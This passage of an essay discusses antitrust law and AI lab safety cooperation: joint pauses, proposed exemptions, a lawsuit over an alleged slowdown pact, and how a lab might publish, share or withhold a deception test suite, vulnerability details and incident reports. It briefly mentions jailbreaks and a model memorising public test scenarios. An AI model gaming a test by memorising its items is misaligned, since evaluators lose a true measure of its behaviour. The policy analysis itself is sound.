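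Two labs that share a technique for detecting deception still decide separately what to build, when to release it and what to charge, and customers may get better products. But if the labs agree to hold back their next models until spring, they stop competing on release dates, and customers have to wait. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, warns that a court could readily see a joint pause as a restriction of output, a classic offence under the Act.

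Good motives may not protect labs from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a national engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about AI safety. One contributor cites the 1978 case and objects to letting agencies excuse harm to competition because of benefits unrelated to competition.

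The Act doesn't restrict most field-wide work, because a lab that publishes a tool by itself hasn't agreed to anything with its competitors. The legal risk is greater when labs privately exchange information, especially about prices or release dates, or when they write a standard that shuts out a smaller company. Fear of the law can also discourage cooperation that a court would allow. Felstead suggests this fear may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025.

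He proposes several ways to reduce that fear:

| Proposal | What it would do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The Act already applies the rule of reason to joint research and limits damages to actual losses, rather than three times that amount. The amendment would add temporary limits on output that respond to a specific danger | Congress would have to pass it |
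| Extend the exemption for cybersecurity | A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A similar exemption would cover dangers from frontier models | Congress would have to pass it |
| Bring back official guidelines | Federal agencies would say which safety research they consider lawful | Private plaintiffs could still sue |
| Use business reviews | The Justice Department would tell labs how it views a particular plan | Labs would need to apply for each plan |

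Only the first proposal deals directly with a joint pause. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have made some progress on guidelines. They withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026. Their examples of possible topics included data sharing but not AI safety. They later extended the comment deadline to May 21, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted that they were still working on the update in July. In November, most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption for AI labs, but many wanted guidance or prompt answers to business review requests.

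In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations between labs. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Six days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint uses the companies' public statements, including those by Amodei and Altman.

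Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself and object only to an agreement between companies. A court will have to decide whether a day of friendly public replies amounts to an agreement. Whatever it decides, the labs' lawyers will probably be more cautious about joint announcements.

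The government has shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, as a personal opinion, that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption together (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

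These objections are much weaker against sharing technical findings. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He is probably right about warnings and test results, since telling a rival about a jailbreak doesn't commit either lab to delay anything.

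### Sorting five pieces of work

Suppose the ten researchers finish their six months with a test suite for deception, a newly found weakness that affects several developers, a training method, an incident report and a file of users' conversations. The lab can divide most of these into parts and treat each part differently:

| | Publish | Share with a restricted group | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | The software, the scoring rules and most scenarios | Some unused scenarios, with independent testers | Nothing |
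| New weakness | An explanation, once most developers have a fix | Full details, with the affected developers and companies that run their models | Working examples that would still succeed against open-weight models |
| Training method | The method and results, if it adds little capability | The method, if it adds a lot | The lab's private training data |
| Incident report | What happened, why, and what the lab changed | Detailed logs, with investigators and the organisations affected | Passwords and personal details |
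| Raw user data | Totals and trends | Records of a serious threat, with the authorities, where the law allows | Everything else |

A lab that has built a test suite for deception should publish it, because rivals and universities can use it and the tests tell an attacker little. Unpublished scenarios let independent testers catch a model that has memorised the public ones. If the suite were about biological weapons, only vetted testers should get the questions.

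A lab that finds a new weakness should tell the affected developers the same day, including rivals outside the Frontier Model Forum. It should set a deadline so that a slow developer can't delay publication forever. It should not discuss prices or release plans with them.

To test the training method, the lab could train two small models, one with the method and one without. If deception falls by half and the scores for coding and mathematics hardly change, the lab should publish the method, even if it loses a selling point. If the method also makes the model much better at programming, the lab should first share it only with developers whose safeguards are at least as good as its own. This leaves out careless developers, who may need the method most, so the lab should set a date to reconsider sharing it more widely.

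A lab should publish an incident report quickly, while other developers can still check for the same fault, and include embarrassing details if they help explain what went wrong. It should keep raw conversations private, because users didn't agree to publication, removing names doesn't always hide who wrote something, and nobody can take the data back once it is published. Other developers can learn most of what they need from totals or from invented conversations that show the same problem.

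### Evidence that labs withhold too much or too little

The closed-door essay proposes letting outside auditors read all of a lab's safety research in confidence. They could record when the researchers finished each unpublished project and why the lab held it back. Suppose they found fifty unpublished projects. Thirty-five were too minor to write up, ten would have helped attackers, and five might have hurt sales or the lab's reputation. If one of those five could fix a serious fault in other developers' models, the lab would be withholding too much. If all five were trivial, complaints of hoarding would look exaggerated.

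Accidents would also provide evidence. If a fault in a rival's model caused harm, and another lab had privately learned to prevent that fault, investigators could compare the dates of the discovery and the accident.

Labs could check whether they withhold too little by counting how often people try a known weakness on their models before and after somebody publishes the details. A sharp rise would suggest that publication helped attackers, particularly if researchers had described similar weaknesses only in general terms and attempts at those stayed level. Labs may also be sharing too much about training methods if rivals adopt a published safety method, find that it makes their models more capable overall, and then release more powerful models sooner without strengthening their other safeguards.
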